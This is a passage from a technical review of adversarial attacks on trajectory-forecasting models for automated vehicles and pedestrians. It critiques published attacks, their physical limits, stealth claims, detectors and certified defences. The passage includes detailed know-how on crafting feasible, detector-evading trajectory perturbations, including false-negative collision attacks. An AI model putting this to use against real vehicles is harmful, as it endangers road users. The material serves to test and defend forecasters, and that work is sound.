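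They test two constraints on the history. One is the time-specific distance. The other applies the path-specific distance to every position and adds a time-specific barrier at the last one, because the car's state at that moment determines whether the turn is still possible. This combination was meant to give the attack more freedom along the road, but it reduced the average largest deviation from 0.84 m to 0.53 m in control-based attacks on ADE without a future constraint.

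Schumann and colleagues attribute this to the combination effectively doubling the penalty on the last position, but their formula implies a much larger increase. The added barrier is not averaged, so the last position has a weight of 1 instead of 1/12. This makes the slope 1.1 even at zero deviation, enough to cancel a gain of one metre of forecast error per metre moved. Dividing the extra term by 12 would make the comparison between the two rules fairer.

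### Steering back to the recorded future

*SA-Attack* uses a simpler method, steering the altered history back to the first recorded future position. Yin and colleagues want to preserve the original driving intention and keep the original destination reachable. The recorded future is unchanged, which makes the forecast error easy to compute.

A car can pass through the right position with the wrong speed or heading. If it arrives at 10 m/s with its heading 10° off, it is moving sideways relative to the recorded path at 1.7 m/s. To follow the recorded future, it may have to lose that sideways speed before the next sample.

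The Opt-end variant of *AdvDO* avoids this mismatch by fixing the current state, but then it cannot alter the part of the history that forecasters rely on most. The method of Schumann and colleagues lies between these two, letting the current state change provided that the car can then drive a path near the recorded one.

### Errors that the constraint does not remove

Schumann and colleagues constrain the altered car's future but still measure forecast error against the recorded future, even though the search also produces the future that the altered car would drive. The path-specific rule lets that car run ahead of the original or fall behind it, so some of the reported error may come from correctly forecasting its new timing. Also measuring the distance from the forecast to the altered future would show how much.

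In *STEP*, the team (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) later applied the constrained attack to rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. They chose this attack so that comparing forecasts with the recorded future would remain meaningful. They report that the ADE of the best of six forecasts rose from 1.74 m to 2.32 m for the forecaster ADAPT with a deviation bound of 1 m, and from 1.65 m to 14.49 m for AutoBot, another forecaster.

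The AutoBot figure probably has another cause besides the attack. With a bound of only 0.25 m, the error was already 14.48 m, and histories computed to mislead ADAPT gave the same value. *STEP* presents this as evidence that attacks transfer between forecasters and that AutoBot is sensitive to tiny changes. But an error that hardly depends on the attack's size or target could also come from a processing step that all the altered histories share, such as the smoothing that *STEP* mentions. Running the same procedure with zero perturbation would distinguish between the two explanations.

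### Hiding a collision

An ordinary collision attack tries to make the ego vehicle expect a crash that will not happen, so that it brakes for no reason. Schumann and colleagues also propose the reverse, a false-negative collision attack, in which the other car is on a collision course but the forecast shows it missing. Let $\tilde y_t$ be the altered car's driven position at future step $t$, $e_t$ the recorded position of the ego vehicle, and $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ the average forecasts from the original and altered histories. The search minimises

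$$L = \min_t \lVert \tilde y_t - e_t\rVert + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \tilde p_t - p_t\rVert .$$

The first term steers the driven path into the ego vehicle. The second keeps the forecast close to what it would have been without the attack.

The experiments used the L-GAP simulator data, in which 16 people drove a car that had to turn left across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle. The oncoming vehicle kept a constant speed and did not react. Trajectron++ received 1.2 seconds of history and produced 100 sampled forecasts of the next 1.2 seconds. The table gives the range over the two distance rules for the history:

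| Attack | Driven futures that collide | Sampled forecasts that collide | Average largest change to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 73.6–74.1% | 1.9–2.0% | 0.42–0.47 m |
| Search attack of Zhang and colleagues | 70.9% | 1.9–2.0% | 0.45–0.48 m |
| Control-based | 72.3% | 1.8% | 0.05–0.07 m |

The paper does not report what share of the recorded futures already collide. It is probably small, because forecasts from the unaltered histories were off by only 0.115 m on average and collided in 1.5% of cases.

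The attacks cause collisions at similar rates, but the collisions themselves are very different. Jeroen Hagenus's 2024 master's thesis, an earlier version of the work by Schumann and colleagues with the same results, shows this in one scene. The position-based attack moved a single future point onto the ego vehicle without moving the rest of the path, which created a jump that no car could make. Only the control-based attack produced a continuous path into the collision.

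None of these runs required the driven future path to stay near the recorded one. The 2025 paper marks the future constraint as absent, and the thesis explains that the closeness requirement applied to the forecast instead. In the control-based runs, the future path still had to respect the limits on acceleration and curvature. Leaving out the closeness constraint is reasonable, since a car that must stay within 0.9 m of a safe path will rarely hit anything. But the driver in these runs does something different from the original driver, so the runs don't test manoeuvre consistency.

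The paper describes the data as 1,024 left-turn trajectories, but according to the thesis, only 53 of the selected samples contain a left turn, and in 973 the car stands still at the junction. If the thesis is right, then even if all 53 turning cars collided, about 70% of the waiting cars must have collided too for the collision rate to reach 72%. Under the limits used, a car at rest can move only about 1.5 m in 1.2 seconds, so the typical collision was probably a waiting car edging into the path of an oncoming one.

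Waiting cars also affect the attacks on displacement error. Suppose an attack alters a waiting car's history so that the car pulls away at 2 m/s² during the last 0.8 seconds. When the forecast begins, the altered car is about 0.7 m ahead of its recorded position and moving at 1.6 m/s. A forecaster that extends this speed has an ADE of about 1.7 m, because the recorded car never moved. That exceeds the 1.03 m average for the control-based attack without a future constraint. To return to the recorded position, the altered car would have to stop and reverse.

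Schumann and colleagues regard the false-negative attack as especially dangerous because the forecaster fails to predict a collision only 1.2 seconds away. An ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 24 m in that time and needs more than 25 m to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes at once. The danger is real, but the altered history seems to contribute little to it. The control-based attack moved the car's history by only a few centimetres and barely changed the forecasts, which were wrong because the car then drove somewhere else.

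To measure how much the altered history contributes, a tester could leave the history unaltered, let the car drive a colliding future from there, and count how many of these collisions the forecaster misses. If it misses about as many as it does with the altered history, the experiment shows that a waiting driver can pull out without warning, which is a problem more for the planner's safety margins than for the forecaster. It would also help to run the later forecasts, because the experiments score only one, and a forecaster updating at 10 Hz would begin to receive the car's new movement a tenth of a second later.

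### An attacker who changes plan

A real attacker need not complete the recorded manoeuvre. A driver may approach a junction intending to turn, notice that the ego vehicle has slowed down, and go straight on instead. Requiring manoeuvre consistency excludes this driver, so whether to require it depends on the purpose of the test.

An attacker who wants to hide a left turn must keep the future path consistent with the altered past, because the attack achieves nothing if the car can no longer turn. Consistency matters much less for the fake lane change that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated, because the harm occurs when the ego vehicle brakes, whatever the attacker does next. A test of that kind of attack should measure the ego vehicle's response, and the recorded future is of little use as a standard.

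A manoeuvre can also be reachable but unlikely. A car that speeds up towards a junction may still be able to turn left, but most drivers who speed up are going straight on, so it is reasonable for a forecaster to learn this pattern. An attacker can still exploit it by speeding up and then turning. The appropriate fix may be a forecast that keeps some probability on the turn, or a planner that allows for it. With 100 sampled forecasts, a tester can count how many include the turn, which an average error over all the samples would hide.

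If the test lets the attacker change plan, the forecast should be compared with the path the attacker then drives. A driver who chooses a path after the forecast can make almost any forecaster wrong, so the test also needs a baseline. A suitable one is the forecast error for a similar change of plan after an unaltered history. Only the difference between the two errors measures the effect of the attack on the forecaster.

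## Setting limits for pedestrian histories

The physical limits in the attacks that Schumann and colleagues review are all based on vehicle motion, expressed as curvature or as the control inputs of a bicycle model. Neither suits pedestrians, who can pivot on the spot, step sideways and stop within a step or two. A pedestrian's recorded position also varies by centimetres even when they walk straight, because the body sways with each stride and the tracker adds error. Limits for pedestrians therefore have to allow sharper turns than a car can make, at much lower speeds, and the smallest perturbations may be no larger than ordinary sway.

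### How quickly people change their movement

Speed is the easiest quantity to limit. *OpenTraj* (2020), a comparison of pedestrian datasets, found that average speeds mostly lie between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. In most of the datasets, a person's speed after smoothing varies by less than about 0.5 m/s over 4.8 seconds. On a treadmill, the participants in *Hysteresis in Center of Mass Velocity Control during the Stance Phase* reached 2.16 m/s on average without running. For running, *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* cites 6.78 m/s for 35-year-old men.

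The most useful acceleration measurements come from emergencies. In *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2021), 22 people crossed a virtual road while a car suddenly approached. Those who backed away had been walking at about 1 m/s. They braked at an average of 2.4 m/s² for 0.73 seconds and ended up stepping backwards at about the same speed. Those who rushed forwards accelerated at 7.4 m/s², but only for 0.12 seconds.

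The standard pedestrian datasets, ETH and UCY, are usually sampled every 0.4 seconds, so an acceleration estimated from three consecutive positions is a weighted average over 0.8 seconds. The forward burst would appear in the data as at most about 2.1 m/s², and the braking as almost the full 2.4 m/s². A limit of about 2.4 m/s² at this sampling rate therefore covers both reactions. But this limit is based on an average for startled volunteers, so a fit attacker who planned the movement could probably exceed it.

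Pedestrians take longer to stop completely than the braking figure suggests. Healthy participants in *Gait initiation and termination strategies in patients with Prader-Willi syndrome* took a median of 1.12 seconds, or about two steps, to stop walking.

None of these experiments measured how fast people turn. Until testers have such a figure, they could apply the 2.4 m/s² limit to the whole change in velocity, including its direction. This allows a change of 0.96 m/s from one 0.4-second interval to the next. A person walking at 1.3 m/s could then turn by about 43° without slowing down, and anyone moving at less than 0.48 m/s could reverse direction. The rule assumes that people can accelerate sideways as hard as they can brake, which needs checking, but it does allow a person who is standing still to pivot.

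### What a shift of a few centimetres requires

At 0.4-second sampling, the difference formula from the section on limits turns a 0.1 m shift of a single position into an acceleration of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.4^2} = 1.25 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

and a shift of 0.2 m gives 2.5 m/s². The table shows what this means for someone walking steadily at 1.3 m/s, who covers 52 cm between samples:

| Shift | Acceleration, one position moved | Speed difference if the shift is along the path | Turn if the shift is sideways | Largest acceleration along one axis if every position can move this far |
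|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.38 m/s² | 0.15 m/s | 7° | 0.75 m/s² |
| 10 cm | 1.25 m/s² | 0.5 m/s | 22° | 2.5 m/s² |
| 20 cm | 2.5 m/s² | 1.0 m/s | 42° | 5.0 m/s² |

A single 10 cm shift is well within what people can do, and the speed difference it causes is about the largest that *OpenTraj* found in ordinary walking. A single 20 cm shift requires roughly an emergency reaction. Most people probably could not follow a path in which neighbouring positions are shifted 20 cm in opposite directions.

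Shifting the last position in the history by 10 cm changes the acceleration by 0.63 m/s², half as much as shifting a position in the middle, because no position follows it. A forward shift also adds 0.25 m/s to the person's latest speed. A forecaster that extended this speed for 4.8 seconds from the shifted position would place the person 1.3 m beyond the original forecast.

A feasible bound for pedestrians would therefore limit speed to about 2.2 m/s for walking (or higher if the attacker may run) and total acceleration to about 2.4 m/s². It needs no curvature limit. As with vehicles, the checks should include the first future positions if the pedestrian is supposed to continue along the recorded path, though a pedestrian can return to that path much more easily than a car can.

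### Twenty centimetres per position

The best-known attack on pedestrian histories has no such limits. *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) altered one person's history so that the forecaster predicted a collision between that person and a neighbour. A collision meant that two predicted positions came within 0.2 m of each other. Since people rarely walk into each other, such a prediction suggests that the forecaster has not learned how people avoid collisions.

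Their deviation bound is $\varepsilon = 0.2$ m per position. The definition takes the Euclidean length of the shift at each time step and requires the largest of these to be at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le 0.2 \text{ m}.$$

However, the algorithm limits each coordinate separately (an $L_\infty$ bound), so a diagonal shift can reach 0.28 m. As printed, it also caps only positive values, so a reimplementation should cap negative ones too.

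The optimiser is projected gradient descent, which runs for at most 100 rounds and stops as soon as the forecast contains a collision. The loss includes a small penalty on the size of the perturbation. It also lets the optimiser select which neighbour and which future moment to target, because the nearest neighbour is not always the easiest one to cause a collision with. On a forecaster called D-Pool, the full loss caused collisions in 88.0% of cases with an average perturbation of 4.2 cm. A simpler loss that pulled the person towards all neighbours at once caused collisions in 44.7% of cases with an average perturbation of 17.9 cm.

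Saadatnejad and colleagues tested six forecasters on the pedestrian datasets ETH, UCY, WildTrack and Stanford Drone. Their attacks raised the share of cases with a predicted collision from 7–16% to 59–90%, with an average perturbation of 3.1 to 11 cm per position.

Those small averages do not show that a pedestrian could walk the perturbed paths. Saadatnejad and colleagues do not limit speed or acceleration, and they note that nothing in the search keeps the perturbation smooth. They also found that the attack tends to make its largest changes near the end of the history. In an extreme case, an average of 4.2 cm over nine positions could mean that only the last two moved, each by 19 cm in opposite directions, which would require an acceleration of about 3.5 m/s².

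Another of their experiments, designed to test a defence, comes closer to a feasible attack. With $\varepsilon$ reduced to 3 cm, predicted collisions on D-Pool still rose from 7.3% to 37.3%. At 0.4-second sampling, changing each coordinate by up to 3 cm can add at most 0.75 m/s² of acceleration along each axis, or 1.1 m/s² in total. Unless the original walker was already accelerating hard, every altered history was within human ability. The 20 cm bound therefore probably overstates what a walker could do, but excluding infeasible paths would not remove the vulnerability.

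### A radius chosen for its effect

In *TRAJPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for calling altered paths "natural" or "feasible" without defining an acceptable perturbation. Their own definition allows each past coordinate of the predicted pedestrian and the neighbours to change by up to a radius $r$. A forecaster is robust if its ADE stays below a threshold (1 m in the main experiments) for every such perturbation.

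The main experiments use $r = 0.03$ m, with further tests at 0.05 and 0.1 m. The paper calls 3 cm "an empirical value", small enough to be acceptable yet large enough to affect the forecasts noticeably. This value is convenient for the test but is not based on how people move. It happens to be small enough that no person would need an unusual acceleration. At 0.1 m some would, because the perturbation can add 2.5 m/s² along each axis.

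Letting the neighbours move is a bigger problem if the result is read as a threat, because a single attacker controls only their own body, while this definition lets everyone nearby shift by a few centimetres in a coordinated way. *TRAJPAC* found that the person's own path often influences the forecast most, so an attacker acting alone may be almost as effective. In one scene, however, the forecaster Trajectron++ was also sensitive to two neighbours who were walking away.

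The verification method draws thousands of random perturbations from the permitted set and fits a linear function to the resulting errors. With 99% confidence, the fit is accurate to within a known margin for all but 1% of random perturbations. Because an attacker would search for perturbations in that 1%, the researchers also ran projected gradient descent on two of the four forecasters. They found no successful attack in any case that the method had passed.

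If a forecaster withstands every perturbation within 3 cm, with no limits on movement, it also withstands the ones that a person could walk. If it fails, the tester still has to check the speed and acceleration of the perturbation that caused the failure, because it may be one that nobody could walk.

### Work since 2023

Later research on pedestrians has mostly pursued guarantees of this kind. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) uses randomized smoothing, which combines the forecasts from many noisy copies of the history. The guarantee covers any perturbation whose total size across all coordinates is at most 0.1 m. At 0.4-second sampling, such a perturbation can add at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, so a pedestrian could walk most of the altered histories. The guarantee is loose, however. For one forecaster, the average FDE was 1.14 m on clean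 histories, but the guarantee only keeps it below 2.07 m.

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to all the paths a forecaster might predict. In one ETH scene, it certifies Trajectron++ against a total perturbation of 0.73 m. That is enough for an extra 11 m/s² of acceleration, which no pedestrian could produce, so the certificate is stronger than a test of human attackers requires. However, it tolerates an ADE of 2 m. With an error that large, someone forecast to be on the pavement could be on the road.

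No 2025 or 2026 attack on pedestrian histories appears to add limits on speed, acceleration or turning. The nearest work, *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026), changes the scenario instead of the history. It simulates 100 individual pedestrians with human-like perception, decisions and motor abilities. For each one, a search varies only how many seconds away the car is when the encounter begins. It looks for the shortest time between either the car or the pedestrian leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. The pedestrian model generates all the walking, so the search cannot introduce impossible movements. The same idea could work for attacks on forecasters, but this study tests the vehicle's controller. *Dynamic Deception*, another 2026 attack, uses deliberate pedestrian attackers, but they mislead the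 car's cameras with patterns printed on their T-shirts.

### Could someone walk the computed path?

A 4 cm change is about 6% of a normal step, and anyone can take a slightly longer step. Making the right change at the right moment several times in a row is harder. According to *Frailty Syndrome as a Transition from Compensation to Decompensation*, young adults take 102 to 117 steps per minute, so a step lasts 0.51 to 0.59 seconds. A history of nine positions spans 3.2 seconds, or about six steps. The search sets all nine positions separately, but a walker changes course mainly by placing a foot, and can do that only about six times in this period.

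The attacker also does not know when the forecaster takes its samples. Suppose the attacker plans to swing 10 cm to the left and back within 0.8 seconds. If the samples fall halfway between the planned times, the forecaster records two shifts of about 5 cm instead of one of 10 cm. Timing errors along the path are larger, since someone walking at 1.3 m/s who is a tenth of a second late is 13 cm behind.

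Last-moment corrections are also unreliable. In *Motor inhibition during voluntary gait initiation in young and older adults*, young adults signalled to cancel a step they were about to take did so in only 57 of 200 trials, mainly when the signal came early. A rehearsed walk avoids this problem but cannot be adapted if neighbours move differently from the plan.

A person probably could not reproduce a computed pattern of 3 or 4 cm shifts, even though each movement is easy. A smoother path is more promising. When Saadatnejad and colleagues smoothed the perturbation with a fourth-order polynomial during the search, and smoothed the history again before the forecast, the attack still caused collisions in 72.0% of cases. A smooth path can exceed the acceleration limit, so it needs the same check as any other. Researchers could test reproducibility directly by having volunteers practise such paths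 in front of a motion-capture system, then feeding their measured positions to the forecaster.

A deviation bound of 20 cm is also too strict in one respect for a deliberate attacker. Over three seconds, anyone can drift half a metre towards the kerb, or step forward as if to cross and then stop. A better search would choose the length, direction and duration of each step within human limits, as control-based attacks choose acceleration and curvature for a car. It could allow larger deviations while leaving the attacker only about six decisions to carry out.

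### Attackers and sensor errors

Saadatnejad and colleagues based their 20 cm limit on the errors of systems that locate people in images, which average more than 0.2 m per frame, rather than on human movement. Under this interpretation, the attack tests how badly the forecast could go wrong if the sensor's errors fell in the worst possible pattern.

In the same study, random noise averaging 19.9 cm raised predicted collisions on D-Pool from 7.3% to only 17.6%, while a computed perturbation about a fifth of that size raised them to 88.0%. The attack result is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary sensor noise would cause a predicted collision.

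Real tracking errors can still be much larger than either bound. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares tracks from a moving robot's camera with human-checked tracks from overhead cameras and reports a distance of 0.66 m between the two histories. Some of these errors occur when people disappear behind others or the tracker confuses two people. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) lists earlier tests that used random position noise with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 m.

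A sensor test should replay measured tracking errors, including how they persist from frame to frame, without applying human movement limits to the recorded positions. When a tracker swaps two people, the recorded position can jump a metre in one frame, and movement limits would exclude the error the tester wants to study. For an attack by a person, the limits apply to the path the person walks, and the tracking errors are then added to that path.

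## Judging whether a trajectory looks like ordinary movement

A path can respect every limit on speed, acceleration and turning and still attract attention. A tester can check whether it obeys traffic rules, resembles recorded driving, escapes an automatic detector, and looks odd to a person watching. These checks often give different results. Rolling through a stop sign at walking pace is illegal, but plenty of real drivers do it and few onlookers would remark on it. Swerving around a fallen branch is legal and makes sense to anyone who can see the branch, yet a dataset may contain no example of it. Ordinary braking for a red light can set off a crude detector. A car that slows gently to a crawl with nothing ahead of it may break no rule, but the driver behind will wonder what is wrong.

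Papers often claim stealth without running any of these checks. Li and colleagues call their perturbations of 0.12 to 0.45 m "barely perceptible" and harder to detect, but report no test with observers or a detector. The phrase suits changes to images better than changes to a car's path, since a sideways shift of 0.45 m seen from 20 m away spans about 1.3° of the field of view, more than twice the width of the full moon. Anyone who had the original path for comparison could see the shift, but nobody on the road has it. It therefore matters much more that the altered path looks like ordinary driving than that it stays close to one particular recording.

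### Traffic rules and the AdvDO human study

Cao and colleagues drew 50 generated trajectories on a map showing lanes, roads and crossings, and asked five licensed drivers to judge them. On average, each driver judged 2.2 ± 1.3 of the 50 to break a traffic rule (4.4% ± 2.6%), for a total of 11 objections in 250 judgments. These objections concern between 3 and 11 different trajectories, depending on how often the drivers objected to the same ones.

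The low figure is mildly reassuring, because *AdvDO* does little to enforce traffic rules. Cao and colleagues describe its collision term as the part that encourages rule-following, but that term depends only on the distance to other road users. Apart from the pull towards the original path, nothing stops the search from sending a car across a solid line.

With only five drivers judging, one strict or lenient driver can shift the average considerably. The drivers also saw still pictures, which don't show speed. A car that brakes and accelerates every half second on a straight road leaves the same line on a map as one that holds a steady speed. Cao and colleagues asked about rules, so a driver who found a path legal but strange had no reason to object.

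The study also reports no judgments of unaltered paths. Recorded drivers break rules too, and a small error in the map can make a lawful driver appear to leave the lane. The attack may therefore have caused every violation, or almost none if the same five people would also have objected to 4% of the recorded paths.

The description also does not specify which variant of *AdvDO* produced the 50 paths. Opt-end stays closer to the recorded path than Opt-init, so a good result for Opt-end would not show that the Opt-init paths, which caused the largest errors, also look like ordinary movement.

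*Beyond Crash* (2026) includes the missing comparison, but for a different kind of attack, which diverts an automated vehicle onto a route the attacker chooses. The researchers compared the diverted vehicle's traffic violations with those in normal driving on the same routes. The diverted vehicle broke stop-sign rules twice, while the normally driven one never did. The researchers argue that these violations resemble the rolling stops human drivers often make. The counts cover the victim's driving, not the attacker's, but a tester can easily adapt the method by running the same rule checks on each recorded path and its altered version. The tester can then report only the violations that the alteration introduced.

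### A blinded test with moving cars

A better human study would show participants what another road user sees. Each clip could be an animation of perhaps ten seconds from the ego vehicle's driver's seat, with the altered stretch somewhere in the middle. The ego vehicle would move as it did in the recording, and the other car would have a realistic body and a heading that follows its path. For trajectories sampled at 2 Hz, the animator has to interpolate between samples, and should use the same method for every clip.

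A path from a vehicle model is smoother than a raw track, so even blinded observers might learn to identify the altered paths by their smoothness. The comparison clips should therefore go through the same vehicle model with zero perturbation. A third set, with random perturbations as large as the attack's, would show whether people react to the attack's particular pattern or to any disturbance of that size. Each observer should see only one version of a given scene.

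The order of the questions also matters, because asking whether a car looks suspicious makes observers look for suspicious behavior. Observers could first describe what the other car did and how they would respond to it, then rate how unusual its driving was, and finally say whether it broke a rule.

A study needs many more judgments than the *AdvDO* study used. Suppose observers call 4% of the unaltered paths odd and 8% of the altered ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about 550 independent judgments of each kind. Thirty people who each watch 20 clips of each kind would supply 600, but judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so a careful study would recruit more people. The researchers should also decide beforehand how small a difference they would accept as "no difference", since a small study can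 easily miss a real one.

### Numerical substitutes

Human studies are slow, so researchers often calculate a score instead. Besides the Fréchet distance, Cao and colleagues compare the original and altered histories with four other measures of similarity, all from a study that fitted material properties to laboratory test curves:

- Dynamic time warping matches the points of two sequences in order, allowing one sequence to run faster or slower than the other, and adds up the distances between matched points.
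- The area measure is the area between the two curves.
- Partial curve mapping looks for the stretch of one curve that best fits the other and measures the mismatch.
- The curve-length measure compares points that lie equally far along the two curves.

The area averaged 0.89 for the search attack, 0.59 for *AdvDO*'s Opt-init variant and 0.30 for its Opt-end variant. The partial curve mapping value was 0.068 for the search attack and 0.021 for both *AdvDO* variants.

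These scores can give a better rating to the less natural path. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s, so that its four positions span 15 m. One altered path runs 20 cm to the left throughout, and another zigzags 20 cm to either side. Dynamic time warping gives both a distance of 0.8 m. The steady shift encloses an area of 3 m² with the original path, while the zigzag encloses only 1.5 m² because it repeatedly crosses the original. The area measure rates the zigzag as twice as similar, although the zigzag requires a lateral acceleration of 3.2 m/s² and the steady shift requires none. The area measure also ignores timing, so a car that brakes and accelerates along its original line scores zero, the best possible score.

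Cao and colleagues' other substitute estimates how much the altered path affects other road users. It builds on a measure of sensitivity, $\text{PI}$, which describes how strongly one vehicle's movement affects the cost of another's planned path. They average it over the $m$ road users within 5 m and take the difference between the altered history $\tilde X$ and the original $X$:

$$\Delta S = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{PI}(\tilde X, X_i) \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{PI}(X, X_i).$$

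In tests on AgentFormer, a forecaster that models all road users and time steps jointly, the change was 2.33 for the search attack, 1.34 for Opt-init and 1.12 for Opt-end. Cao and colleagues conclude that their paths alter behaviour less. This is useful evidence that an attack does not, for example, cut in on a neighbour. But a car with nobody within 5 m can swerve wildly without affecting the score. In the formula as printed, increases and decreases also cancel when averaged over many scenes. And it is hard to know whether 1.12 is small without knowing the typical difference between two ordinary drivers in the same situation.

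### A detector based on acceleration

Zhang and colleagues tested whether software could recognise their attacks. Since the altered paths changed acceleration so often, they calculated the variance of each track's acceleration,

$$\text{Var}(a) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean of the $n$ accelerations, and flagged any track above a threshold. On three-second tracks from Apolloscape, this rule caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of normal tracks. It did better than a support vector machine, a standard learned classifier, that used the size and direction of the acceleration. The results were similar for all three forecasters. Zhang and colleagues had set the threshold with random perturbations of normal tracks, so the detector recognised attacks that it had not been tuned on.

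Much of the overlap with normal driving arises because variance ignores the order of the accelerations. A driver who cruises and then brakes for a light might produce accelerations of 0, 0, −3 and −3 m/s², with a variance of 2.25. A car that alternates between +1.5 and −1.5 m/s² has the same variance. Counting how often the acceleration changes sign would separate these two cases. A three-second track at 2 Hz also yields only four or five accelerations, too few to estimate variance reliably.

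The detector's 27% false-alarm rate is too high to justify any drastic response. If one car in 10,000 is carrying out an attack, the detector raises about 3,000 false alarms for every attack it catches. With ten cars nearby, it has about a 96% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, assuming independent errors. Zhang and colleagues used the detector only to decide which tracks to smooth before forecasting. This reduced the forecast error under attack by 12% and raised the error on normal tracks by 6%. Smoothing every track reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the error on normal tracks by 28%.

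Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some normal tracks look just like attacks, which also helps the attacker, and they take this overlap as a sign that their attacks could occur naturally. That is fair for those tracks, but a detector catches 88% of the attacks, so most of them do not look like typical Apolloscape driving.

The 88% figure probably depends on the attack's limits. On Apolloscape, the jerk bound lets a car alternate between accelerating and braking at about 4.2 m/s² from one sample to the next. The nuScenes bound allows less than 1 m/s², which would be much harder to tell from normal driving. The search also had no limit on variance. An attacker who knew the detector's threshold could add such a limit, though the attack would then cause less forecast error. The error that remained would be a better measure of how well the detector works.

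Smooth attacks already exist. In the hidden lane change, the altered path was smooth for most of its length, and neither smoothing nor training on randomly perturbed tracks protected the forecaster. A control-based attack could add the same 1 m/s² to every acceleration, which would leave their variance unchanged. Schumann and colleagues chose control-based attacks for their work on defences partly because, they argue, simple filters cannot easily detect them. This is plausible, but they do not test the attacks against a filter.

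### Learned detectors

A detector can also learn what normal driving looks like from a car's path and the road together. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) built two such detectors for the Argoverse datasets. Both start with a network that summarises a car's recent path, the lanes and the surrounding traffic in 128 numbers.

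The first detector trains on both normal and attacked scenes. It learns to pull the summaries of normal scenes together and push those of attacked scenes away, and a classifier then separates the two groups. The second trains only on normal scenes. It compresses each scene into ten numbers and learns to rebuild the path from them. Three of the numbers describe whether the car is going straight, left or right, one describes how closely it follows the car ahead, and six cover everything else. At run time, the detector treats any path it rebuilds badly as abnormal.

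Jiao and colleagues report that both detectors improved on earlier methods, and they also tested them on kinds of attack absent from training. They write that the altered and normal histories "look very close to human eyes". This is their impression of some plots, not the result of a study, but it illustrates why detection by people and detection by a network should be tested separately, because a network may detect a pattern that people miss.

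Any such detector needs a threshold, and the right value varies with the traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues this about detectors that monitor forecast error. On several benchmarks, the error switched between a low and a high mode as conditions changed. The proposed detector estimates the current mode, adjusts its threshold, and raises an alarm when the excess error accumulates. It can help a planner recover from an attack, but it cannot judge a path in advance, because it can measure a forecast's error only after the car has moved.

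### Learned models of driving as constraints

An attacker can also use a model of normal driving, generating paths with a network trained on recorded traffic instead of limiting acceleration and curvature. Such a model could capture driving habits that physical limits don't, such as slowing before a bend.

In *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan, Wang and Li (2024) train two networks against each other. A generator produces misleading paths and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic driving. A vehicle model then adjusts each path so that a car could drive it. The authors report a stronger attack than an earlier method on three datasets. However, the discriminator assessed the paths before the vehicle model adjusted them, so the final paths may look less realistic.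 Running them through a separately trained detector would show whether they still pass. The authors have also published a detector for adversarial trajectories, so they were well placed to run this test.

Cao and colleagues object to learned models altogether. They cite STRIVE, which uses a learned traffic model to alter a recorded scene until a collision becomes likely. In one of its scenes, a car drives on the wrong side of the road to hit the automated vehicle. They consider such unrealistic behavior a fundamental limitation of learned models, because datasets contain almost only safe driving and a model cannot reliably generate behavior absent from its training data.

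The objection identifies a real weakness. A learned model is most accurate where it has seen many examples, while a search for harmful paths moves towards whatever worsens the outcome, which may be far from those examples. But one bad scene does not show how often this happens, and a map check would have caught it. A strict limit on how far the path may stray from the recorded one would also make ending up in the wrong lane less likely. The opposite error, rejecting realistic driving, is harder to catch. Datasets contain few aggressive merges or emergency vehicles, so a learned constraint may reject driving that is rare but real, even though an attacker could drive that way.

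### Attacks designed for stealth

In *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attacks differ so much from human driving that an anomaly detector would easily flag them. Their attack scores paths in Frenet coordinates, which describe a car by its distance along the road and its offset to the side. A car that follows a bend perfectly has a constant offset, so these coordinates separate ordinary cornering from drifting within the lane, while plain $x$ and $y$ coordinates mix the two. They also use Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a strict limit with a weighted penalty for exceeding it. This usually makes the search easier, but the final path needs a separate check against the original limit.

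Dong and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in over 87% of cases on two forecasters and two datasets, more often than any attack they compared it with. They also report that it withstood noise from the perception software, transferred between forecasters and made an automated vehicle brake hard in a production-grade simulator. These tests mostly measure effectiveness. A claim of stealth depends on how many paths both succeed and escape a detector, which can't be determined from the success rate alone.

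*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a path into a few numbers and rebuilds it. The compressed form closely resembles the one in the second detector of Jiao and colleagues, with one number for the spacing between vehicles, three for the intended direction and the rest for everything else. The attack changes these numbers and rebuilds the path, aiming to make the forecast enter the lane just ahead of the ego vehicle. A detector that relies on rebuilding errors might miss these paths because a very similar network produced them, but Bai and colleagues do not test this.

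They ran 250 tests per forecaster on Argoverse and compared their attack with three others. They took the idea of a "dangerous appearance" rate from Dong and colleagues:

| Forecaster | Attack | Success | Breaks physical limits | Dangerous appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorNet | Search | 49.6% | 62.4% | 89.6% |
| VectorNet | Search, corrected limits | 47.2% | 0% | 57.6% |
| VectorNet | SA-Attack | 85.2% | 0% | 21.2% |
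| VectorNet | EL-Attack | 89.2% | 0% | 6.0% |
| TNT | Search | 11.6% | 14.8% | 52.4% |
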